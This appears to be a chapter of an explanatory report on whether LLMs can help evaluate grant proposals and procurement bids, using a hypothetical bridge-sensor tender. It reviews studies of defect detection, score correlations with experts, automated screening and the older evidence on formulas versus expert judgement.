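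Specific questions can also replace the open-ended summary, as in a compliance check. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes this method for patients with heart failure. The researchers listed the information doctors need about the disease, had an LLM find each item and linked the answers to the source documents. In a small pilot, doctors who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts more efficiently without losing accuracy.

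For the bridge tender, the questions might include "Who is the lead engineer?", "Does that person work for the company now?" and "Which tasks depend on people the company has yet to hire?" An unanswered question leaves a visible gap, so the evaluator knows where to look. But the list covers only the problems that someone anticipated. A vacancy is easy to anticipate, but if company B discloses on page 88 that its only sensor supplier is being sold, the LLM may have no question under which to report it.

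### Planted defects in six grant proposals

An LLM has to detect a proposal's weaknesses before it can describe them. Thorne and colleagues tested detection by introducing flaws into real proposals and checking whether LLM reviewers commented on them. They used six computer science proposals from one university, submitted to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council between 2023 and 2025. The council had funded two, rejected one and not yet decided on the other three.

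The researchers devised 42 kinds of damage, each of which made a proposal worse in one of six respects:

- To damage the budget, they inflated or cut the costs, or removed the justification for them.
- To damage the timeline, they squeezed tasks into too little time or put milestones in an illogical order.
- To damage the team's competence, they removed or replaced key people, or deleted evidence of their skills.
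- To damage the fit with the funder's call, they changed the aims of the call so that the proposal no longer suited it.
- To damage clarity, they replaced exact figures with words such as "many", made the methods vague or left abbreviations unexplained.
- To damage impact, they deleted expected benefits or substituted irrelevant beneficiaries.

They compared three ways of setting up the review, all using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model that they could run without sending confidential proposals elsewhere. In the first, the LLM read the whole proposal at once, together with the call and the review guidelines. In the second, it reviewed four groups of sections separately: the vision and approach, the team, the resources, and the ethics. In the third, it played five reviewers with different priorities, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods. The five wrote reviews and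 ranked one another's work, and a "chair" combined the results.

Three other LLMs then judged whether each review had identified the planted defect. To count, a review had to criticise the defect or an obvious consequence of it, rather than make a complaint that could apply to any proposal. A person also judged 50 cases. Two of the LLMs agreed with the person every time, and the third agreed less often.

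The reviews detected 21.2% of the defects across more than 7,000 tests. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often each set-up clearly identified each kind of defect. It excludes partial identifications.

| Kind of defect | Whole proposal at once | Section by section | Five reviewers and a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 26% | 36% | 25% |
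| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All defects | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The LLM did best on fit with the call, but this result is the least reassuring because the researchers had altered the call rather than the proposal. They suspect that the model's training data included many funding calls, which helped it detect that the altered ones were unusual. It would not have had that advantage with an unpublished proposal.

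The LLM missed most defects in clarity. None of its reviews identified an unexplained abbreviation or a missing connecting phrase. Thorne and colleagues think it worked out the meaning from context and so found nothing to criticise. Some of these defects are trivial, and a specialist who knew the abbreviation might not have complained either. But experienced reviewers whom the researchers consulted beforehand had raised unexplained abbreviations and missing background as problems. A vague method can also hide the fact that an applicant has not decided what to do.

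The competence results are the most relevant to the bridge tender, since a missing lead engineer is a defect in the team. Even the best set-up identified only 11% of competence defects. The test was harder than bid A in one way, because the researchers removed information without leaving a notice, whereas company A discloses its vacancy on page 143. An LLM that reads that page must still recognise the vacancy as a weakness and connect it to the 9-month schedule.

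Reviewing section by section worked better than reading everything at once, probably because the LLM had less text to handle at a time. But if an agency copied this method and reviewed staffing and the schedule in separate passes, neither pass would include both halves of the problem in bid A. The agency could add a final pass that checks the staffing findings against the schedule.

The section-by-section reviewer was also much harsher, scoring proposals about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale. Of its sampled comments, 48% were negative, compared with 17% for human reviewers. A reviewer that criticises more has more chances to hit a planted defect, so the higher detection rate does not by itself show better judgement. But its scores were more consistent. About half of the variation in its scores came from differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single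 reading and 11% for the five reviewers. The five-reviewer method processed seven to eight times as much text as the single reading but detected no more defects.

Thorne and colleagues also compared the LLM's comments with those of human experts on two of the proposals. The experts more often gave a broad assessment, for instance that the applicants had dealt adequately with ethics. The LLM raised specific points about data governance, data-protection law and environmental sustainability, which experienced reviewers thought too minor for a funding panel. People who assessed the comments were more likely to agree with praise than with criticism, especially when the LLM had written the comments. The weaknesses in the LLM's drafts would therefore need closer checking than the strengths.

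The study tested one small model on six proposals, so it cannot show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Some of the planted defects were cruder than the flaws in real proposals, and the researchers regard their detection rates as upper bounds on the LLM's sensitivity. They did not ask people to find the same defects, so the study does not show whether human reviewers would have caught more than 21%.

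### The case for a second reader

People miss a great deal. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors were no worse at catching omissions than other errors, but they still missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues also audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public datasets. Every note differed from the consultation transcript in at least one material way, and missing facts were the most common problem.

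AI summaries are sometimes better than human ones. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave the AI's summary a higher average rating in 25 of 70 simulated cases. In those cases, the AI tended to do better because it did not omit important information. Some of the clinicians' summaries lacked detail or context, and one left out something significant. An evaluator with 2,400 pages to read on a tight schedule could easily make similar omissions.

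Evaluators can therefore reasonably use an LLM as an additional reader. If the evaluator and the LLM each have a 30% chance of missing the vacancy, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Their mistakes will not be fully independent if both are more likely to miss details in the later pages of a long bid. They will be even less independent if the evaluator reads the LLM's output first, because she may then look mainly for what it mentions. She should therefore record her own findings before opening it.

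The comparison with experts gives some support to this use. The LLM's comments often raised points that the experts had not, and only about 2% of all comments contradicted another reviewer's. According to Thelwall and colleagues' summary of the study, LLMs gave reviewers some useful suggestions but were not good enough to replace them.

As a second reader, the LLM should return passages instead of polished findings. The agency could ask it to quote, with page numbers, any sentence in each of the twelve bids that suggests the bidder might miss the promised schedule. An irrelevant quotation would take the evaluator a minute to check. A quotation from page 143 would show her a passage she had missed, and she could decide for herself whether it was a weakness and how serious. A draft finding would already contain that judgement, and she might defer to it because it was written persuasively. A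 later section discusses this problem.

This arrangement improves the evaluation but saves little time, because the evaluators still read everything. An agency that needs to save time could have one of the three evaluators read each bid in full while the other two work from the LLM's passages. On the figures used above, the chance that all three overlook the vacancy would be about 9%, compared with 2.7% for three independent readings and 30% for a shared summary.

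## Scoring, ranking and screening out weak proposals

An evaluator can check a finding drafted by an LLM against the bid, but she can't check a score that way. If an LLM gives a bid 4.7 out of 6, she can judge that number only by how well the same method has scored other proposals. Most of the evidence on this comes from research funders, who keep both the applications and the scores that experts gave them.

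### How an LLM produces a score

For their test on UK grant applications, Thelwall and colleagues put the assessment criteria from the funder's website in the prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives with each application. One version of the prompt explained each criterion and another only named it. Both included the funder's scale, from 1 ("poor") to 6 ("exceptional"), and an instruction to write an assessment before giving a score.

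An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so it may give the same application 4 on one run and 5 on the next. The researchers therefore ran each version five times, with small changes of wording such as "assess" or "judge", and averaged the ten scores. If an application gets 4 four times and 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests it is slightly better than one that gets 4 every time. Averaging reduces random variation but not an error that recurs on every run, such as overlooking the schedule because the software has dropped the image of it.

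The last step is to turn the averages into ranks, because the scores themselves are misleading. In one funding round, the reviewers' average score was 4.37, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82, while the best LLM's average was 4.70, with a standard deviation of only 0.29. A 4.4 from this LLM was therefore about one standard deviation below its own average, which would correspond to roughly 3.5 from the reviewers, even though 4.4 is better than "very good" on the funder's scale.

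A funder with hundreds of past scores can make that conversion, but an agency with twelve bids for bridge sensors probably cannot. The agency might learn from a ranking that bid A came seventh, but not whether its staffing is "good" or "marginal", and the first-ranked bid in a poor field may still be unacceptable. A ranking also comes without findings, so the evaluators would still have to produce the ratings themselves.

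### The test on 2,267 UK applications

The applications came from four funding rounds in 2023, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Outside reviewers had scored each application, and panellists, who recommend which projects to fund, had then scored the shortlisted ones.

Thelwall and colleagues tested six open-weight models: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The largest Gemma, which they had chosen in advance as their main model, did best. The table shows its average rank correlations across the four rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean identical orderings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

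| | LLM with the experts' average | LLM with individual experts | Individual experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panellists | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.26 is low. Given two applications, this LLM would pick the one the reviewers preferred about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The LLM agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.19 versus 0.24). The 0.26 measures its agreement with the reviewers' average, which is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out, so it does not show that the LLM did better than a human reviewer.

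The gap is much wider for panellists, but they may have agreed with each other more than they would have independently, because they had all seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments, which the LLM had not, before giving their own. The shortlist also excluded the weakest applications, which left smaller differences to detect.

Several features of the test could have limited the LLM's performance. The researchers had only the vision and approach sections of each application, but kept the criteria on the team, ethics and costs in the prompt. The LLM therefore had to score a team's ability without the section that described the team. Because the human reviewers had more information, Thelwall and colleagues regard their correlations as conservative. The funder also required models that could run in a secure offline environment, which ruled out commercial frontier models and made the largest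 open-weight ones impractical. Size alone did not determine the result, though, as the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were slightly larger than the best Gemma model but matched the reviewers less closely.

### The limit that disagreement sets

Reviewers disagree so much that no scorer could match their average closely. Suppose each reviewer's score combines a view that qualified reviewers share with an individual part that depends on the reviewer's tastes, knowledge and mood. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the shared view accounts for 24% of the variation in scores and the individual part for 76%.

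When a funder averages three scores, the shared part stays at 0.24 and the individual part shrinks to a third of 0.76, or about 0.25. The shared view then accounts for 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.25), or 49%, of the variation in the average. This figure is the average's reliability. The general rule, for *k* reviewers whose scores correlate at *r*, is the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

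A scorer that always matched the shared view would correlate with the average at 0.70, the square root of 0.49. The LLM's correlation of 0.26 is therefore out of a possible 0.70 rather than 1.

The calculation assumes that every application had three equally good reviewers whose errors were unrelated, but the number of reviewers varied, usually between two and six. The formula was also designed for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, so the results are approximate.

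On the same assumptions, a fourth reviewer would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other three. This is another fair comparison for the LLM, which at 0.26 again does somewhat worse than a person.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM could replace one reviewer in the first round. The average of three reviewers would correlate at 0.70 with the shared view, and the average of two at 0.62. Adding the LLM to two reviewers would raise the correlation to about 0.66, recovering about half of the loss, provided that the LLM's errors are unrelated to theirs. The funder would first have to rescale the LLM's scores to the same spread as the reviewers', because the raw scores would be too close together to affect the ranking much.

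### Older proposals and stronger models

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used a similar method on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. The same Gemma model did best, with scores that correlated at 0.33 with the experts' average. For the 26 applications scored by two expert panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

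Gemma's correlation was 0.33 when it was given only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it was given the full text. The sample is too small to show that the full text made the scores worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns rather than meaningful evaluations. This is a serious problem for the bridge tender, because an LLM that scores bid A equally well from its summary is not using page 143.

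The Swedish test also shows why an agency shouldn't treat several LLMs as a panel. The LLMs' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other on average, but at only 0.22 with the experts' scores. If three LLMs all rank bid A first, they may all be giving weight to something that experts consider unimportant.

Tests with stronger models have used shorter or more artificial material. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the originality of 98 research ideas that experts had already rated. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared several LLMs, including Claude 4.8, with two experts on 50 AI-written research proposals. In an older test, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored 138 business plans from a start-up competition. Three to five investors had judged each plan.

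The right-hand column below estimates how closely one more expert would have matched the average. The estimate is based on how much the experts agreed with each other and on the assumptions described above.

| Test | LLM with the experts' average | One more expert with that average |
|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues, outside reviewers | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Thelwall and colleagues, panellists | 0.17 | 0.50 |
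| Sandström and Thelwall | 0.33 | 0.62 (a second panel) |
| *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, three LLMs averaged | 0.36 to 0.38 | 0.33 (half of the experts) |
| *IdeaScientist*, best three LLMs | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim | 0.52 | 0.38 |

*IdeaScientist* treats its LLMs as a reasonable proxy for experts because their figures of 0.51 to 0.59 are close to the 0.56 agreement between the two experts. This comparison repeats the mismatch between an average and an individual. The LLMs were close to the proper figure of 0.63 but still below it.

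The LLMs beat the human figure in two rows of the table, and one of those rows is for GPT-3.5, by far the oldest model listed. The business plans suited it, as they were about 1,500 words long and the researchers had excluded the 593 of 731 that were not written entirely in text. GPT-3.5 agreed with the investors most closely on the plans' financials (0.57) and least on innovation (0.21). The differences between the tests therefore seem to depend at least as much on the material and the experts as on the strength of the model. None of these tests combined a frontier model, full-length applications and the scores of the people who had reviewed them, so they don't show how well such a model would score a 200-page bid.

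The highest correlations come from a physics facility. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* reports that rankings built from Gemini 2.5 Flash's pairwise comparisons had correlations with the human rankings of 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds, typically about 0.6. Some of the researchers' choices make this result look stronger than it is. They used the human score to break ties in the LLM's ranking. The correlations rose to at least 0.5 when they removed the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings differed most, but removing disagreements will always increase agreement. The prompt also told the LLM to assume that the facility's scientists had already found each experiment feasible, so people had done that part of the evaluation.

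### Why agreement with experts is not enough

All these figures rest on the assumption that the experts' scores are right. The "shared view" in the Spearman-Brown calculation is whatever reviewers have in common, including any prejudice they share. Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that women among the Swedish applicants had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. An LLM that matched those panels perfectly would have reproduced the disparity.

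Comparing rankings with later results would be a better test than comparing them with opinions, but results are hard to obtain. The physics facility compared the LLM's and the experts' rankings with the number of publications from each accepted experiment. Neither ranking clearly separated the productive experiments from the unproductive ones. On one instrument, for example, the LLM scored 0.48 and the experts 0.47 on a measure of how highly each had ranked the proposals that led to publications. The study's conclusion that the LLM was no worse than people at spotting proposals likely to lead to publications is correct, but neither was much good at it. The comparison also leaves out every rejected proposal, because those experiments never took place and could not lead to papers.

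An LLM can also have preferences that experts don't share. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared plans for eight research projects. One researcher and three AI systems each wrote a one-page plan for every project, starting from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists and two frontier LLMs of mid-2026 then scored the 32 plans out of 5, without being told who had written them.

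| Scorer | Average for AI-written plans | Average for human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The physicists saw no difference overall, while both LLMs favoured the AI-written plans by almost a point. Both LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave their lowest average for AI-written plans to those by an older Claude model, so a preference for their own developer's models does not fully explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only eight human-written plans, each a page long. But both LLMs also correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans, so they had evidently detected differences in style that could have influenced their scores.

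In the bridge tender, a preference like this could penalise company B if its engineers wrote their own bid and company A used an LLM. Testing the scorer's overall agreement with experts might not reveal the problem. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to research proposals that people had developed with AI than to those that people had developed with each other, whereas a human panel saw little or no advantage. The study recommends checking agreement separately for each group. An agency could do this by having the LLM score past bids, if the agency has enough that it knows were written with AI and enough that it knows were written without it.

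### Dropping proposals before experts read them

A funder that doesn't trust an LLM to choose which proposals to fund may still want it to remove the weakest ones. Screening needs less precision than ranking, because mistakes in ordering the middle of the list do no harm. The serious mistake, as in a compliance check, is to drop a strong proposal.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and drops the 200 with the lowest LLM scores. The table shows what the funder would lose if the LLM's scores correlate at 0.26 with the experts' average and both sets of scores are normally distributed. For comparison, it shows a random cut and a cut by one human reviewer, whose scores would correlate at 0.34 with the average of three others.

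| How the funder chooses the 200 | Dropped from the experts' bottom 200 | Dropped from the experts' top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest LLM scores | 62 | 22 |
| Lowest scores from one reviewer | 70 | 17 |

The LLM does clearly better than chance and not much worse than one person. But a funder with 200 grants to give would lose 22 (about 11%) of the top 200 applications, as ranked by its experts, to reduce its reviewing by a fifth. If it dropped only the lowest 50 applications, it would lose about four of the top 200.

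Replacing one of three reviewers with the LLM looks like a better option. It would cut human reviewing by a third instead of a fifth, and at least two people would still read every application.

A screening test on real proposals produced much larger losses. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic screens on 959 proposals to a national programme in India, 323 of which a committee had selected for expert review. One screen used an LLM to judge whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes, and the other searched the objectives for keywords that people had chosen for this programme.

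| | Keyword rules | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals kept | 370 | 244 |
| Committee's choices kept (of 323) | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices dropped | 68 | 175 |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The LLM would have dropped more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to read. Its accuracy was 72%, little better than the 66% achievable by rejecting all 959 proposals. The LLM was not just stricter than the keywords, because only 61% of the proposals it kept were the committee's choices, compared with 69% of those the keywords kept.

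The comparison doesn't show that keywords are generally better, because the screens tested whether a proposal was on topic, not whether it was good, which favours a well-chosen list of words. The researchers also gave the LLM fixed exclusion rules to make it conservative, which may have caused some of the losses. They don't name the model or, as Thelwall and colleagues note, explain their methods in detail. The result does show that a funder should test a screen on past proposals before using it, and count the good ones it drops.

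### The "la Caixa" procedure

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used AI screening in a live competition for health research grants. The competition receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in twenty.

The Foundation's tool is a set of trained classifiers, although later studies describe the Foundation as using LLMs. It consists of three fairly small language models trained on the texts and peer-review scores of proposals from earlier rounds. Each model places a new proposal in a top, middle or bottom class, and the tool flags the proposal only if all three place it in the bottom class. The models receive no personal information about the applicants.

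Two experienced reviewers then look at every proposal that all three models have flagged, more briefly than in a full review. If either reviewer has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review with the rest, and it is removed only if neither does.

In 2022, the Foundation ran the procedure alongside its normal process without letting it affect any decision. The models unanimously flagged 116 of 546 proposals and the reviewers kept 30 of those, so the procedure would have removed 86. One of the 86 won funding in the normal process. At a success rate of around 5%, removing 86 proposals at random would have cut about four winners, so the procedure did better than chance, but it still made the kind of mistake it was designed to prevent. The funded project differed from those that usually succeed, and some of the normal reviewers also had doubts about it because they thought its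 impact would be too local.

In 2023, the Foundation used the procedure to make actual screening decisions. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, the reviewers kept 35 of those, and the Foundation removed the other 63, about 13% of the total. One of the 35 reached the interview stage but did not win.

The 2023 figures cannot show how many good proposals the Foundation lost, because nobody gave the 63 a full review. The 2022 trial could show this only because every proposal also went through the normal process. The problem may grow over time, because the Foundation retrains the models each year and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect screened-out proposals to serve as further examples of the bottom class. If the models wrongly reject an unusual kind of project, retraining on those rejections could reinforce the error. The Foundation could guard against this by sending a random sample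 of the flagged proposals to full review each year.

The article, which the Foundation's staff wrote with its suppliers, reports other weaknesses. Applicants could not appeal against removal. The reviewers knew that the models had flagged the proposals they were reviewing and worried that knowing this would make them less neutral, a problem discussed in a later section. Several reviewers thought the savings were too small to justify the effort, and some suggested holding a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The Foundation rejected that idea, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature.

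Rankings by the Foundation's own experts show why it is safer to screen out the weakest proposals than to choose among the best. In 2020, proposals moved an average of 3.8 places in a list of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews, compared with about 4.0 if the list had been shuffled at random.

The procedure also requires many similar past competitions. The Foundation could not use it for its innovation programme because there were too few past proposals and their criteria and format had varied too much. An agency buying bridge sensors for the first time would be even less able to use it. The agency would also gain little, since dropping the bottom fifth of twelve bids would leave evaluators with only two or three fewer to assess. In US source selection, the contracting officer can narrow the field by setting a competitive range, but only after the evaluators have assessed the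 bids.

### Right decisions, wrong reasons

Innovation prizes have a stronger case for early screening because of the number of entries they attract. MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems, worked with two business schools to build a tool that estimates how likely each entry is to pass the first stage. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool marks each entry "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", and staff decide the entries in the last group. (MIT Solve's entries also featured in an experiment on how people respond to an AI's advice, which a later section covers.)

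Staff audited 80 of the entries that the tool had passed or failed by itself and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that staff would have failed, which is the less serious kind of mistake. In the other two, it had failed an entry that staff would have passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of them. The other was a mistake, though they thought the entry would not have reached the semi-finals.

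The audit is reassuring but small. MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 were fails, so the share of rejections that were wrong can't be calculated. If only 20 were fails, one mistake would mean that 5% of rejections were wrong.

The tool's good record is partly due to doubtful cases being left to people. Staff rejected most of these "To Review" entries, from 59% in the economic category to 73% in health, and only 3% of the group reached the semi-finals. MIT Solve is considering stricter thresholds so that the tool rejects more of them automatically. Rejecting all of them would eliminate about 30 future semi-finalists for every 1,000 entries. Stricter thresholds could remove many entries while losing few semi-finalists if the future semi-finalists had higher estimated chances than the rest. There is some evidence for this, since the entries that staff advanced had higher estimates on average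 than those they rejected.

The tool was much worse at explaining its decisions. Staff found at least one of the tool's reasons wrong in 53% of the entries that both they and the tool had failed. The most common errors concerned how well the idea fitted the competition and how it used technology. The tool's longer written explanations did better, but staff considered only 63% clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve has decided not to use them as feedback yet.

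A prize organiser can accept this, since it may owe the losers little explanation, but a US agency owes losing companies a debriefing. If an LLM ranked bid A last because of its style and then gave an inadequate maintenance plan as the reason, the ranking might still match what the evaluators would have decided after reading page 143. But at the debriefing, the company could point to a sound maintenance plan in its bid and ask what the agency had actually evaluated.

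## Whether a formula beats expert judgement

Psychologists have had evidence since the 1950s that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts working from the same information, and often better. The case for reserving ratings for people assumes that people are good at rating, which this evidence gives reason to doubt. If the finding also holds for bids, an agency that requires an official's overall judgement may be using the worse method.

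### Collecting information and combining it

A clinician predicting how a patient will fare collects information from sources such as interviews and tests, then combines it into a prediction. She can combine it in her head or use mechanical combination, which applies the same fixed rule or formula to every case. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which method predicts better. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, he put this question at the centre of applied psychology.

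In the bridge tender, an evaluator collects information when she finds the vacancy on page 143. She combines it when she decides how heavily to weigh weak staffing against a short schedule.

Meehl had only about 20 comparisons, but they strongly favoured the formula. Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

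Even a simple formula can beat expert judgement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes formulas that convert each piece of information to a common scale and add the results. For graduate students at the University of Oregon, researchers added an admissions test score, undergraduate marks and the selectivity of the student's previous college. The sum correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave the students, while the admissions committee's own ratings correlated at only 0.19.

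That comparison is weaker than it looks. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -0.24 to 0.56. But Dawes found the same pattern in other studies. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

| Prediction | Human judges, on average | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
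|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year marks, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year marks, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, as long as good marks counted in a student's favour. Fitted weights did best in the first row, where the researchers had data on 861 patients. Equal weights did better than fitted ones in the next two rows, with ten measures and only 90 students. None of the methods predicted very well. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the professors' ratings.

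### Why adding up works

Part of the explanation is statistical. If *k* measures each correlate at *v* with the outcome and at *c* with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at:

*kv* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*)

If three measures each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.44. Each measure has its own errors, and these partly cancel out when the measures are added.

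Experts also add up measures, but not the same way each time. An evaluator might let a short schedule outweigh weak staffing in bid A and then do the reverse in bid F, whereas a formula applies the same weights to both. Dawes describes studies that tested how much this matters. Researchers worked out the weights that best reproduced a judge's own predictions, then used a formula with those weights in place of the judge. In most of the studies, the formula predicted better than the judge. It contained no knowledge that the judge lacked, so the improvement must have come from applying the weights consistently.

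The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers, who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, against 43.3 for formulas modelled on their judgements. A second researcher rescaled the data and found that most of the formulas then outperformed the officers. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly.

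Mood, tiredness and the order of the bids also don't affect a formula. How much they affect experts is less clear. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas, then a second set of seven a median of 23 days later. Both sets included the same idea from a recent paper in the researcher's own field, and the researchers weren't told it would be repeated. The reliability of the overall scores for that idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. On the 0-to-10 scale, a change in a researcher's score had to be about 4.4 points to clearly exceed random variation.

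So the researchers often disagreed with themselves, but the study gives little support to the usual explanations. The idea's position in the list, the quality of the ideas before it and the time of day made no detectable difference. The average score rose by only 0.44 points, which could be chance, so "drift" may also be the wrong word.

Zhang and colleagues also did not detect any change in how much weight the researchers as a group gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria. But the scores on those criteria were unstable, with a reliability of 0.60 for originality, 0.52 for how easily someone could carry out the idea and 0.28 for clarity. A formula would have combined the scores consistently, but its result would still have depended on the scores the researcher gave that day.

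### What the formula needs from people

Most of this evidence comes from settings in which researchers could later check which predictions were right. A procurement agency can see how the winner performs, but never learns how the losing bidders would have done. It also has few similar cases to learn from. Dawes estimates that weights fitted to past cases need 15 to 20 of them per measure before they beat equal weights. For a tender with three criteria, that means 45 to 60 comparable completed contracts.

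Equal weights don't require past cases, and Dawes recommends them even where nobody can measure the outcome, if people know which measures matter and whether a higher value is better or worse. This is reasonable, but the agency would be relying on results from student admissions and psychiatry, and it couldn't check whether they hold for its own purchases. The results also vary by field. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that, in the few studies available, rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgement.

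Experts also supply much of what goes into the formula. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Dawes concludes that people, and especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. For a technical evaluation, this is a reason to calculate the total by formula, but not to take the rating of each criterion away from the evaluators.

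Sometimes a single fact should override the formula. Meehl's example was a formula that reliably predicts when a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind the formula. Company B's disclosure on page 88 that its only sensor supplier is being sold might be such a fact.

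Experts may treat too many cases as exceptions to a formula. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula to distinguish psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. The clinicians' own errors were presumably less obvious to them. An agency can limit unwarranted exceptions by requiring anyone who departs from a total score to name the fact that justifies the change, the page where it appears and the criterion it affects.

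### The bridge tender as a sum

Suppose the agency scores the bridge bids from 1 to 5 on three criteria and weights the technical approach at 0.5, the schedule at 0.3 and staffing at 0.2. The evaluators first miss the vacancy in bid A and then correct their scores.

| | Approach (0.5) | Schedule (0.3) | Staffing (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A, vacancy missed | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Bid A, vacancy found | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
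| Bid B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.9 |

Bid A wins by 0.4 at first and loses by 0.9 after the correction. The sum is correct and easy to check both times. The hard part is finding page 143 and deciding that the vacancy makes 9 months implausible.

The choice of weights matters less than a committee might expect. Equal weights would also put bid A ahead before the correction. Afterwards, bid B is at least as good on every criterion, so no set of weights could make bid A win.

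It matters much more whether every evaluator hears about the vacancy. If only the evaluator who rates staffing does, bid A's staffing score falls to 2 while its schedule score stays at 5. Its total is then 3.9, and the two bids tie.

### Structured judgement

Structured judgement falls between a formula and an unaided overall impression. Evaluators work independently, rate each criterion separately, and form an overall view only after all the ratings are complete. This keeps a good first impression of bid A's approach from influencing the scores for its schedule.

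Dawes describes how this approach settled a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should carry. The police chief wanted a hollow-point bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had policymakers and the experts answer separate questions. Policymakers said what mattered, which was stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those criteria without having to say which was best.

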